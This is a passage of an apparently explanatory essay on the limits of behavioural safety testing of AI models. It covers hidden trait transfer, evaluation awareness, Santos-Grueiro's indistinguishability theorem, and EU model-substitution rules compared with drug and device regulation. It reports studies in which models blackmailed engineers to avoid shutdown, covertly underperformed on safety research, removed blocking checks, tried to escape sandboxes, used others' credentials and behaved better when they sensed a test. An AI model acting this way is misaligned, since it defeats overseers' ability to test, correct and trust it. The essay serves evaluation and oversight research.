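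Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7. The two changes are uncorrelated, so multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. This gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the trait now dominates.

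Egan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks and recovered animal preferences without telling the method what to look for. Exaggerating the direction it found made the model bring up the animal in unrelated conversations, which shows an auditor what the trait is. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely affected performance on the tasks. But the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret it. It can also miss traits that vary between datasets or that help with the tasks. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait which transfers so unevenly is less of a threat, which is reasonable for a favourite animal. But a harmful habit that passes only through programming data would still be a problem for anyone who uses the student to write programs.

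### Tracking where data came from

This method can work only if someone knows which datasets came from the same teacher. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the source of training data and testing the model that generated it for unwanted traits, although they didn't try this. With a record of the source, someone could tell two teachers apart even if both wrote the same sentence.

The experiments indicate that such a record should name the model that generated the text and the model it started from, because a student with the same starting point is at much greater risk. It should also include the teacher's instructions and any fine-tuning, since the two teachers in the paraphrase experiment were the same model and differed only in their instructions.

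A dataset's record should also include how the data was selected. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, a technique that starts with existing prompts, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. It measures how much more strongly a model favours the preferred response when instructed to love owls, then keeps the examples with the largest increases. Training on these examples can make a student model fond of owls even though no owl-loving model wrote any of the text, so a record that listed only who wrote the text would omit the selection that produced the effect.

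Knowing the source doesn't make the data safe. Choosing a teacher from a different model family should greatly reduce the risk but may not eliminate it, given the weak transfer that Tang, Anand and Paulo found. Testing the teacher is not enough either. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference for bears, and varied where in each document the statements about bears appeared. Teachers trained with the statements at the start preferred bears about as strongly as those trained with them at the end, but passed on much less of the preference. Two teachers can therefore score the same on a test of a trait and still have different effects on a student, so a developer who needs to rule out a particular trait should test the student as well.

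## Can tests of behaviour tell a safe model from one that behaves safely only when tested?

Testing a student model for an unwanted trait shows how it behaves during the test, but its users care how it behaves afterwards. Two models can behave equally well in every test and still differ in use, because the tests may have left out the situations where they differ, or one model may react to signs that it is being tested.

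### One reward, several goals

The problem can arise even if no model ever notices a test. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles competently, so its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it was using them for the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

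The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the training levels never separated the two goals, just as demonstrations may fit several reward functions. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

Earlier training can determine which of several values a language model picks up from the same examples. Anthropic researchers gave two models an extra stage of training, based on a different specification of values for each model, and then fine-tuned both on the same examples of cheese preferences. The preferences each model then expressed on unrelated subjects, such as literature, transport and art, matched its own specification. In another experiment, the extra stage followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations improved behaviour in complex tasks where the model acts as an agent.

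OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares training on documents about well-behaved AI with training on documents about badly behaved AI. Models trained on the two sets differed clearly on tests that resembled the documents, but scored about the same in ordinary chat and agentic tasks. A developer who had run only the tests resembling the documents would have expected a difference in use that the chat and agentic tests did not show.

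### Training on the test

How a model reached its score therefore matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up an earlier study in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Teaching Claude why*, explains that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate automated audit that the researchers had kept out of training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved alignment more widely, although neither resembled the tests.

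Suppose one model stops blackmailing after training on blackmail scenarios, and another stops after training on documents about the constitution. Both score the same on the blackmail test, but we should expect the second to behave better in other situations, because the first may have learned only how to act in scenarios where an engineer has a secret.

Training against benchmarks doesn't always produce such a narrow fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once. Their best methods also improved results in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark the agents had not optimised, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Perhaps optimising several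 benchmarks at once makes a fix that suits only one of them less likely, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

An audit is a test as well, so a model might pass it and still misbehave later. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what follows from this for any test of behaviour, using these terms:

- An evaluation regime $E$ is a finite procedure for testing a model. It can produce only a finite set of transcripts, $\mathcal{H}_E$, each a sequence of inputs and responses.
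- A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how a model behaves in every possible interaction, including those that no test covers. The policy it implies is $\pi_\theta$.
- A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal $Z$ that carries information about whether a test is going on. The signal might be the wording of a prompt, and the model needn't have any concept of a test.
- The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis contains every hypothesis that gives the same probabilities to all the results the evaluator could observe. It is an equivalence class for a metric that records the whole probability distribution over results.

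The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes behaviour only within $\mathcal{H}_E$, that the hypotheses under consideration include some whose policies depend on $Z$, and that two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, have policies that coincide throughout the test but diverge outside it. Under these assumptions, no test using this regime can tell $\theta$ from $\theta'$ by behaviour alone.

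To prove it, we write out the probability of a transcript $h$ with inputs $o_1, o_2, \dots$ and responses $a_1, a_2, \dots$:

$$P_\theta(h) = \sum_z w_z \prod_i q_i \, \pi_\theta(a_i \mid c_i, z),$$

where $w_z$ is the probability of signal $z$ during the test, $q_i$ is the probability that the evaluator supplies input $o_i$ given the conversation so far, and $c_i$ is that conversation with $o_i$ added. (The paper uses an integral over $z$, which also covers continuous signals.) We can then compare the factors for the two hypotheses:

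1. The probability of each signal, $w_z$, depends on the test and not on the hypothesis, so it is the same for both.
2. The probability of each input, $q_i$, depends only on the evaluator's procedure and the conversation so far, so it is the same too.
3. The two policies give every response the same probability, because they coincide throughout the test.
4. Every transcript is therefore equally probable under $\theta$ and $\theta'$. So is every score or verdict that someone computes from transcripts.

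Repeating the same test a million times does not help an evaluator tell the two hypotheses apart, because both predict the same results. The paper also presents an example language model built to show that such a policy can exist in practice.

### How much depends on evaluation awareness?

The proof is short because the third assumption is that two hypotheses agree on the whole test. Santos-Grueiro notes that such hypotheses must exist because the test is finite, unless something else constrains what models do outside it. The proof never uses the assumption about evaluation awareness. Suppose one model refuses all requests for help with burglary, and another refuses all except those in Welsh. If the test contains no Welsh, they get the same score, although neither reacts to signs of a test.

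If a model can't tell when it is being tested, we can learn a lot from ordinary sampling. If it fails on none of 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one real request in a thousand. A type of request that makes the model fail could escape notice only if it were rare. This reasoning breaks down if the model responds differently to the same requests when they come with signs of a test, because its failure rate in real use could then be anything.

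Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the test, but only half the time in use. One agent always takes the safe path. The other takes it only where there are plenty of guardrails, and otherwise tries a shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. If we treated the test as a fair sample of use, the second agent's eight test failures would give 95% confidence that its true failure rate was below 0.015%.

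A few test bridges without guardrails would have exposed this agent. The theorem implies only that the tests would then fail to distinguish some other pair of hypotheses, and those might be much less plausible. A test can also mislead when the model doesn't notice it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a cybersecurity test that a model takes for real work. The test still fails to predict the model's behaviour because the model's eventual job is different.

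The paper also gives a limit on how much behaviour can change between test and use. Let $R$ be the regime, test or use, each with probability one half, and let $Z$ now be everything the model observes. The model's action can't carry more information about $R$ than its observations do, and from this it follows that

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z; R)}.$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference, over all sets of actions, between a set's probability in the test and its probability in use. The mutual information $I(Z; R)$ measures how much the observations reveal about which regime the model is in. It is 0 if they reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they reveal the regime completely.

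Suppose a model's observations let it guess the regime correctly 60% of the time, whichever one it is in. Then $I(Z; R)$ is about 0.02 and $V$ is at most about 0.2, so a model that never misbehaved in the test could misbehave in up to 20% of real cases. Lowering that limit to one case in a thousand would require the guess to be right no more than 50.05% of the time. Realistic tests therefore limit large changes in behaviour, but a model with even slight evidence of which regime it is in could still misbehave in rare cases.

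### Do current models notice tests?

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviewed transcripts of automated audits using tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge then rated the findings. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge connected internal signs that the model thought it was being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe than it is. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

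The effect can run in either direction. In *WARP*, a study of agents that use web browsers, it made models look safer. The tests measure how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in web content. When six frontier models were asked what they thought each of 4,608 test runs was for, they classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. *WARP* reports that adding an explicit statement that the task was an evaluation lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark. Adding neutral text of the same length did not lower it, so the longer prompt was not the cause.

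*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found the opposite. All six models it compared responded worse to warnings in a safety test than in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 points. If the models with the smallest and largest gaps had scored the same on the test, they would have been about 27 points apart in real use.

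The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was about. In their written reasoning, they mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the aim was to resist malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. These figures show only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right objective substantially raised their success rates, and telling them the wrong one substantially lowered them. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

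*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar result for an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request, depending on the experimental conditions, when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability rather than a test of its limits. Measuring only whether a model notices a test is therefore a poor guide to how its behaviour will change.

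A newer model may react to a sign of testing that its predecessor mostly ignored. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative, but it is a clear example of how one extra sentence can make the same model look much more honest. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, which had no such trap.

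### What tests still show

A single failure can show that a model doesn't always behave safely, even though no number of passes can prove that it does. The theorem doesn't affect this, and Santos-Grueiro says tests can detect specific failures and show that certain kinds of misbehaviour don't occur under test conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that search for failures by changing a task, watching the response and adapting their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to escape a restricted environment and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

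Comparing matched tasks can expose a difference in behaviour even when no single transcript looks wrong. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, discusses OpenAI findings from coding tasks that differed only in whether the prompt presented them as safety or capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed such underperformance, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and monitors did not flag the underperformance. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that it was strategic, but the comparison measures the change in behaviour whatever the motive.

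Adding varied test cases, such as requests in Welsh, can reduce the number of hypotheses that fit all the results. More realistic tests help in another way, by giving models fewer signs that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests resemble deployment and limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. OpenAI replays real conversations with identifying details removed, using another model to simulate the responses of software tools. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the situation is artificial, and later models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not.

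Watching models in real use avoids much of this difficulty because the tasks are real. But serious failures may be too rare to appear, monitors may miss them, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. Some failures would also be too harmful to wait for.

Even an imperfect test can help someone choose between models. OpenAI points out that in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, although the test understated how well they would do. The test was therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often each would fail.

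### Does simplicity break the tie?

Someone might accept the theorem and still think that a model which passes many varied tests is probably safe. We rarely prove that only one hypothesis fits the evidence, and we don't usually need to. A model that behaves well everywhere seems simpler than one that behaves well only when it detects a test, so perhaps we should consider it more likely.

Bayes' theorem shows what this reply can achieve. Suppose that before testing we think there is a 60% chance that a model is safe everywhere, a 10% chance that it is safe only in tests, and a 30% chance that it is unsafe everywhere. The first two kinds of model are certain to pass, and the third has a 1% chance of passing. After a pass, the probabilities are about 85%, 14% and 0.4%. The test has raised our confidence that the model is safe in use from 60% to about 85%. But a model that is safe everywhere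 is still six times as likely as one that is safe only in tests, as it was before, because both were certain to pass. Any further confidence that the model isn't merely behaving for the test has to come from the starting probabilities or from some other kind of evidence.

Simplicity is a weak guide to those starting probabilities. In CoinRun, the wrong goal, running to the right, was arguably simpler than the intended one, finding the coin. And if a model already distinguishes tests from real tasks for other reasons, making its behaviour depend on the distinction may add little complexity. Anthropic's cheese experiment suggests that a model's training history is better evidence, because earlier training affected which values the models learned from the same fine-tuning examples. Knowing how a model was trained can therefore make one hypothesis more credible than another, even if both predict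 the same test scores. For example, if developers trained the model on cases much like the test, that is a reason to give more weight to a narrow fix.

### Can evidence from inside the model separate the two?

The theorem covers only what evaluators can learn from inputs and outputs. A model's weights determine its responses to every possible input, including those that no test contains, so in principle they hold the missing information. Two models with the same test results can differ internally, as can two networks that draw the same skull. But it is difficult to find the relevant difference among billions of weights.

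Reading the model's written reasoning is the easiest method, but a model may react to a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed rarely mentioned a test, even in scenarios about agents that misbehave, so it looked for signs of test awareness in their internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

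Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs that it is being tested. If the model then starts to misbehave, its good behaviour may have depended on those signs. A talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an earlier experiment of this kind on written reasoning, in which covert misbehaviour increased after researchers removed passages that mentioned a test. But an intervention can have side effects, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls it a core difficulty to check that the change comes from removing the model's awareness of the test. An equally strong but unrelated intervention, like the neutral text in the browser study, would be a useful control.

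It is harder still to show that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* asks how much of a model someone would have to understand, 90% or 99.99%, to be sure they hadn't missed a deceptive mechanism. A commenter on the post replies that someone who understood 99.9% could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. That would avoid the need to prove that nothing was missed, but nobody yet understands a frontier model nearly that well. As with tests of behaviour, finding a problem is much stronger evidence than failing to find one.

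In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, for which Lindsey writes, was focusing on uses of interpretability that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If such a tool links a model's good behaviour in a test to signs that it is being tested, the developer should give that behaviour less weight as evidence of how the model will behave in real use. If the tool finds no such link, the developer still needs to know how often it would have detected one.

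## What do rules on substitution require besides equal scores?

Developers often release a cheaper or slightly changed version of a model they have already tested. Repeating every test on each version would be expensive, so a regulator may let evidence about the old version count for the new one if the two are close enough. Medical regulators have had rules like this for decades, and the European Union has had one for AI models since 2025. All of these rules face the same logical difficulty in defining "close enough".

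### Ten small steps

Suppose a rule accepts a new version of a model if its accuracy is within 2 points of the previous version's. The original scores 80%, and each of its ten successors scores 1.5 points less than the one before. Every successor passes, but the last one scores 65%, 15 points below the original.

This can happen because being within 2 points is not transitive. The original is within 2 points of its first successor, and the first successor is within 2 points of the second, but the original and the second successor are 3 points apart. In general, $k$ steps with a margin of $m$ allow a total drift of up to $km$, so with any margin above zero, a long enough chain can drift by more than 2 points. A margin of 0.2 points would keep ten steps within 2 points overall, but each comparison would then need a hundred times as many test questions.

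Requiring statistical evidence of equivalence slows the drift but does not stop it. In the earlier example with 3,780 mathematics problems, a version would pass the two one-sided tests only if its observed loss was below about 0.9 points. Ten versions that each barely passed would still lose almost 9 points in total.

If each change of 1.5 points were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total change after ten steps would typically be about 5 points. But the changes often go in the same direction because they have a common cause. A developer who keeps cutting costs will tend to reduce the model's accuracy each time, and one who keeps improving a model will tend to also make it more capable of harm.

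The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original. The rule then accepts the first successor and rejects the second. Any number of versions can pass, but no two that pass can differ by more than 4 points.

### Luce's cups of coffee

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described the same problem in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker has no preference between them. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also have no preference between one cube and five, but most people prefer one to the other.

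Luce's solution was to let preference depend on a threshold. If $u(x)$ is the value of $x$ and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that the drinker notices, then

$$x \text{ is preferred to } y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(x) > u(y) + \delta,$$

and the drinker is indifferent when the values differ by $\delta$ or less. A preference with this structure is a semiorder. Definite preferences are still transitive, because if $x$ beats $y$ by more than $\delta$ and $y$ beats $z$ by more than $\delta$, then $x$ beats $z$ by more than $2\delta$. Only indifference fails to carry over.

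We can often separate two items that seem equal by comparing each with a third. The original model and its first successor are within 2 points of each other, but the second successor is within 2 points of only one of them. Luce used such comparisons to recover a finer ranking. The relation "within the margin of exactly the same items" is transitive, and it separates all eleven versions in the chain of models. A tester who compares each new version with several older ones can therefore notice a drift that comparing it with only the previous one would miss.

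### Where to draw the lines

In *Identity and Discrimination* (1990), the philosopher Timothy Williamson calls two things indiscriminable for a person at a given time if that person cannot then know that they are distinct. This relation isn't transitive either. We may be unable to know that $x$ differs from $y$ or that $y$ differs from $z$, yet know that $x$ differs from $z$.

Williamson asks which equivalence relations come closest to a relation of this kind. One approach groups two things whenever a chain of indiscriminable pairs connects them. This puts all eleven models into one group, including the ones that score 80% and 65%. The other approach merges as much as possible without grouping two models more than 2 points apart. We could then pair the original with its first successor, the second successor with the third, and so on. But we could also leave the original on its own and pair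 the first successor with the second, and the scores give no reason to prefer either grouping.

Any rule that sorts the models into groups must therefore either group the best with the worst or separate some neighbours that are only 1.5 points apart. Most regulators would rather separate the neighbours. An exam with a pass mark of 70 also separates candidates who score 69 and 70. The exact mark is partly arbitrary, but it prevents a series of small concessions from ending in a pass for someone who scored 40.

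### The European rule

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

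In Appendix 2 of that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out when a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must judge this separately for each systemic risk. The model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could lead to the harm.
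2. On all relevant light-weight benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models, for instance in their architecture, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other good reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

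The benchmarks measure capabilities that could do harm, so a lower score counts as safer, but equal scores are not enough on their own. If a provider retrains the reference model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, its scores on tests of biological knowledge may stay the same, but it fails the requirement about known differences because its safeguards are weaker. If the provider instead connects the model to laboratory equipment, this may create a new way for it to cause harm. These requirements partly serve the purpose of the substitution condition, since they make the provider consider differences that matter to the risk and that the benchmarks may miss.

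### How large is negligible?

The rule needs some tolerance. Without it, a new model that was only as capable as the old one would have an even chance of failing any given benchmark by scoring higher, and would pass ten independent benchmarks only about once in a thousand tries. But tolerance also makes drift possible. Unlike "no higher than", the relation "no higher than, within a margin" is not transitive, so a series of substitutions could each stay within the margin while together exceeding it.

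The Code gives no figure for a negligible margin, and Singh's audit of compressed models showed how hard it is for outsiders to check a term like this without a figure. The Code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, which should make the rule stricter where the evidence is weak. For example, a score only 1 point above the reference on a short test may not rule out an increase large enough to matter.

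A model could also score low because it holds back during the test. Samwald and colleagues require the benchmarks to follow the chapter's rules for model evaluations, which require state-of-the-art methods to minimise this risk. It is harder to regulate how thoroughly a provider looks for other differences. The Code's requirement concerns known differences, and a provider that investigates less will know of fewer. Providers must have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, which the Code presumes for every model they developed themselves. But developers can miss differences even between their own models, such as the churn in compressed copies.

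### What the status exempts a model from

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, uses Anthropic's models to explain the rule's purpose. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, it can put most of its effort into showing that Opus, the largest, is safe. It then has little extra to do for Sonnet and Haiku if they have similar safeguards. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

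The exemptions mostly concern outside scrutiny:

| Usual commitment | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Qualified external evaluators test the model for the risk | Not required |
| After release, external evaluators get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| The AI Office, which supervises these providers, gets an updated report on the provider's most capable models at least every six months | Not required if the model has the status for every identified risk |
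| The provider publishes a summary of its report on the model, where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |

A provider can also skip publishing a summary of its general safety framework if all its models have this status. It still has to evaluate each model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report explaining how the model and its reference meet the criteria.

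The case for these exemptions is strong when a provider releases a smaller model trained the same way as a larger one. External evaluators are scarce, and their time is better spent on the more dangerous model. The case is weaker when the provider's own tests are wrong, because external testing is one of the main ways to find that out.

### How long can a chain get?

The Code limits drift by restricting which models can serve as a reference. Normally, a reference model must have completed full risk assessment and mitigation, its risks must have been found acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report on it. The provider must also have no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

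Suppose model A has had a full assessment, and model B qualifies by comparison with A and skips external testing. The provider then makes C, which is slightly more capable than B. If B can't serve as a reference, the provider has to compare C with A or give C a full assessment. With a tolerance of 2 points, C could qualify by comparison only if it scored at most 2 points above A, however many models the provider had released in between.

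The Code doesn't explicitly bar B from being a reference, but its wording suggests that B can't be one. If a reference model loses its status, a provider that can't find another must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for any model that relied on it. This implies that B hasn't yet completed the full process. A provider could reply that B did complete it, because it did everything the Code required of B. On that reading, ten models could each rely on the previous one, and only the provider's judgement about material increases in risk would stop risk from drifting upward. Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading, but an explicit ban on such chains would be safer.

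An exception lets models that were on the market before the chapter's publication serve as references without a full assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about them and has no good reason to think their risks unacceptable. If testers missed a dangerous capability in one of these models, a later model could have the same capability and still qualify. The later model can't itself serve as a reference under the exception, though, because it came out after the Code. The exception also matters less over time. The best models of December 2026 are far more capable than those of July 2025, so they could hardly pass a comparison with one, although smaller models still can.

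Comparing one risk at a time leaves another gap, because a provider could choose one reference model for cyberattacks and a different one for loss of control. The new model might then be no better at hacking than the first reference and no better at working independently than the second, yet combine two abilities that neither reference had together. The benchmark comparison would not reveal this, so the provider would have to notice it when considering new ways the model could cause harm.

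The Code provides for mistakes about a reference. If a model loses its reference status, the provider has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it or to do everything it had skipped. Those models can stay on the market in the meantime.

### Criticism and enforcement

While experts were finishing the Code, the think tank interface argued that third-party assessment should be the default, with an exemption only for providers that can't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final text has a similar exemption and gives a 20-business-day public call as an example of a sufficient search. But it also exempts similarly safe models, whether or not an assessor is available.

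Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that safety claims depend on providers' decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For Appendix 2, such a disclosure could include the reference model, the benchmarks and the margin. At present, the provider has to justify its use of the rule only to the AI Office. Since it need not publish a summary of the report on a similarly safe model, outsiders may never learn that it used the rule.

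METR (2025) gave providers some help in applying it by publishing a sample safety framework with a section on similarly safe or safer models. Companies also publish their general approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the public summary of its framework under the Code.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An incident can matter to more than one model, because it may give a provider good reason to doubt a reference that other models rely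 on.

CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where the AI Office and signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. These clauses, which appear in some companies' frameworks, let a company consider changing its safety approach if competitors release more capable but possibly unsafe models. The AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If two companies repeatedly use such clauses to accept slightly more risk than the other's latest model poses, both can end up accepting far more risk than they did at first.

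In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting asked for the chapter to be updated regularly, such as every two years. In September 2026 the Commission was still offering the July 2025 version. A revision could easily add a rule against chains and a requirement to state the margin in advance.

### Generic drugs

In the United States, a generic drug must generally have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration as the brand-name drug. Its manufacturer usually gives both products to volunteers and measures how much of the drug enters the blood, in total and at the peak. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 80% and 125%. This amounts to two one-sided tests on the logarithms of the measurements. Because $1/0.8 = 1.25$, the result is the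 same whichever drug is the denominator.

A generic that averaged 85% of the brand, with an interval from 79% to 91%, would fail because the interval extends below 80%. The rule therefore doesn't let a generic deliver 20% less of the drug, as people sometimes think. Barbara Davit and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 2,070 studies of approved generics in 2009 and found that the average difference from the brand was about 4%. The FDA uses narrower limits for drugs such as warfarin, where a small change in dose can be dangerous.

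The FDA has manufacturers compare their generics with a designated reference, normally the brand-name drug, which prevents small differences from accumulating. If manufacturers could compare each generic with the previous one, ten successive products that each delivered 90% of the one before would end at 35% of the original. Two generics can still differ from each other by more than either differs from the brand. A generic that delivers 88% as much as the brand and another that delivers 112% may both pass, but the second delivers 27% more than the first.

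Average blood levels can also hide differences between patients, much as average accuracy hides churn. Statisticians distinguish prescribability (whether either product would suit a patient starting treatment) from switchability (whether a patient already taking one can safely change to the other). In the late 1990s the FDA considered a test of individual bioequivalence that would address switching directly, but kept the comparison of averages as its usual standard.

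### Biosimilar and interchangeable products

Biological medicines, such as antibodies made in living cells, are too complex to copy exactly. US law therefore has a separate category for biosimilars, each of which must be highly similar to its reference product and have no clinically meaningful differences from it in safety, purity or potency. The reference must be a single product approved on its own full application. A biosimilar can't be the reference for another biosimilar, so US law explicitly bans the chains that the EU Code bans only by implication.

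A biosimilar can also be designated interchangeable, which lets a pharmacist substitute it for the reference product without asking the prescriber, subject to state law. To qualify, the manufacturer must show that the biosimilar can be expected to produce the same clinical result as the reference in any given patient. If patients take it more than once, switching back and forth must also be no riskier than staying on the reference. This is required because repeated switching can have effects that a single substitution doesn't, for example if alternating between products provokes an immune reaction.

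The FDA used to expect manufacturers to test this in switching trials. A 2023 review by its researchers covered 5,252 patients who had switched between a biosimilar and its reference, and found no difference in deaths, serious adverse events or the rate of stopping treatment. In June 2024 the agency proposed that most applicants should no longer need such trials, and in October 2025 it announced further steps to make the status easier to obtain. The legal distinction remains, but a manufacturer can now usually meet the higher standard with laboratory and other existing evidence. This change seems reasonable, because the agency made it after seeing what happened when patients switched.

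### The ancestry of a hip implant

In the US, a manufacturer can get many kinds of medical device cleared by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, called a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, they must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, and the chain can go back to devices sold before the law took effect in 1976, many of which the FDA had never assessed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

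Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). It led to DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a large metal ball moves against a metal cup. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, some of them early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial because each comparison was supposed to connect it to devices that were already acceptable.

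DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. Some had tissue damage from metal debris. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full applications, with evidence of safety and effectiveness, for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

Small differences accumulated along the chain, and a new implant could also take its cup from one predicate and its ball from another, though nobody had tested the combination in patients. A provider could exploit the same gap under the EU Code by choosing a separate reference for each risk. When an old predicate failed, the devices descended from it weren't automatically removed, whereas the Code gives providers six months to deal with the loss of a reference.

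### What carries over to AI models

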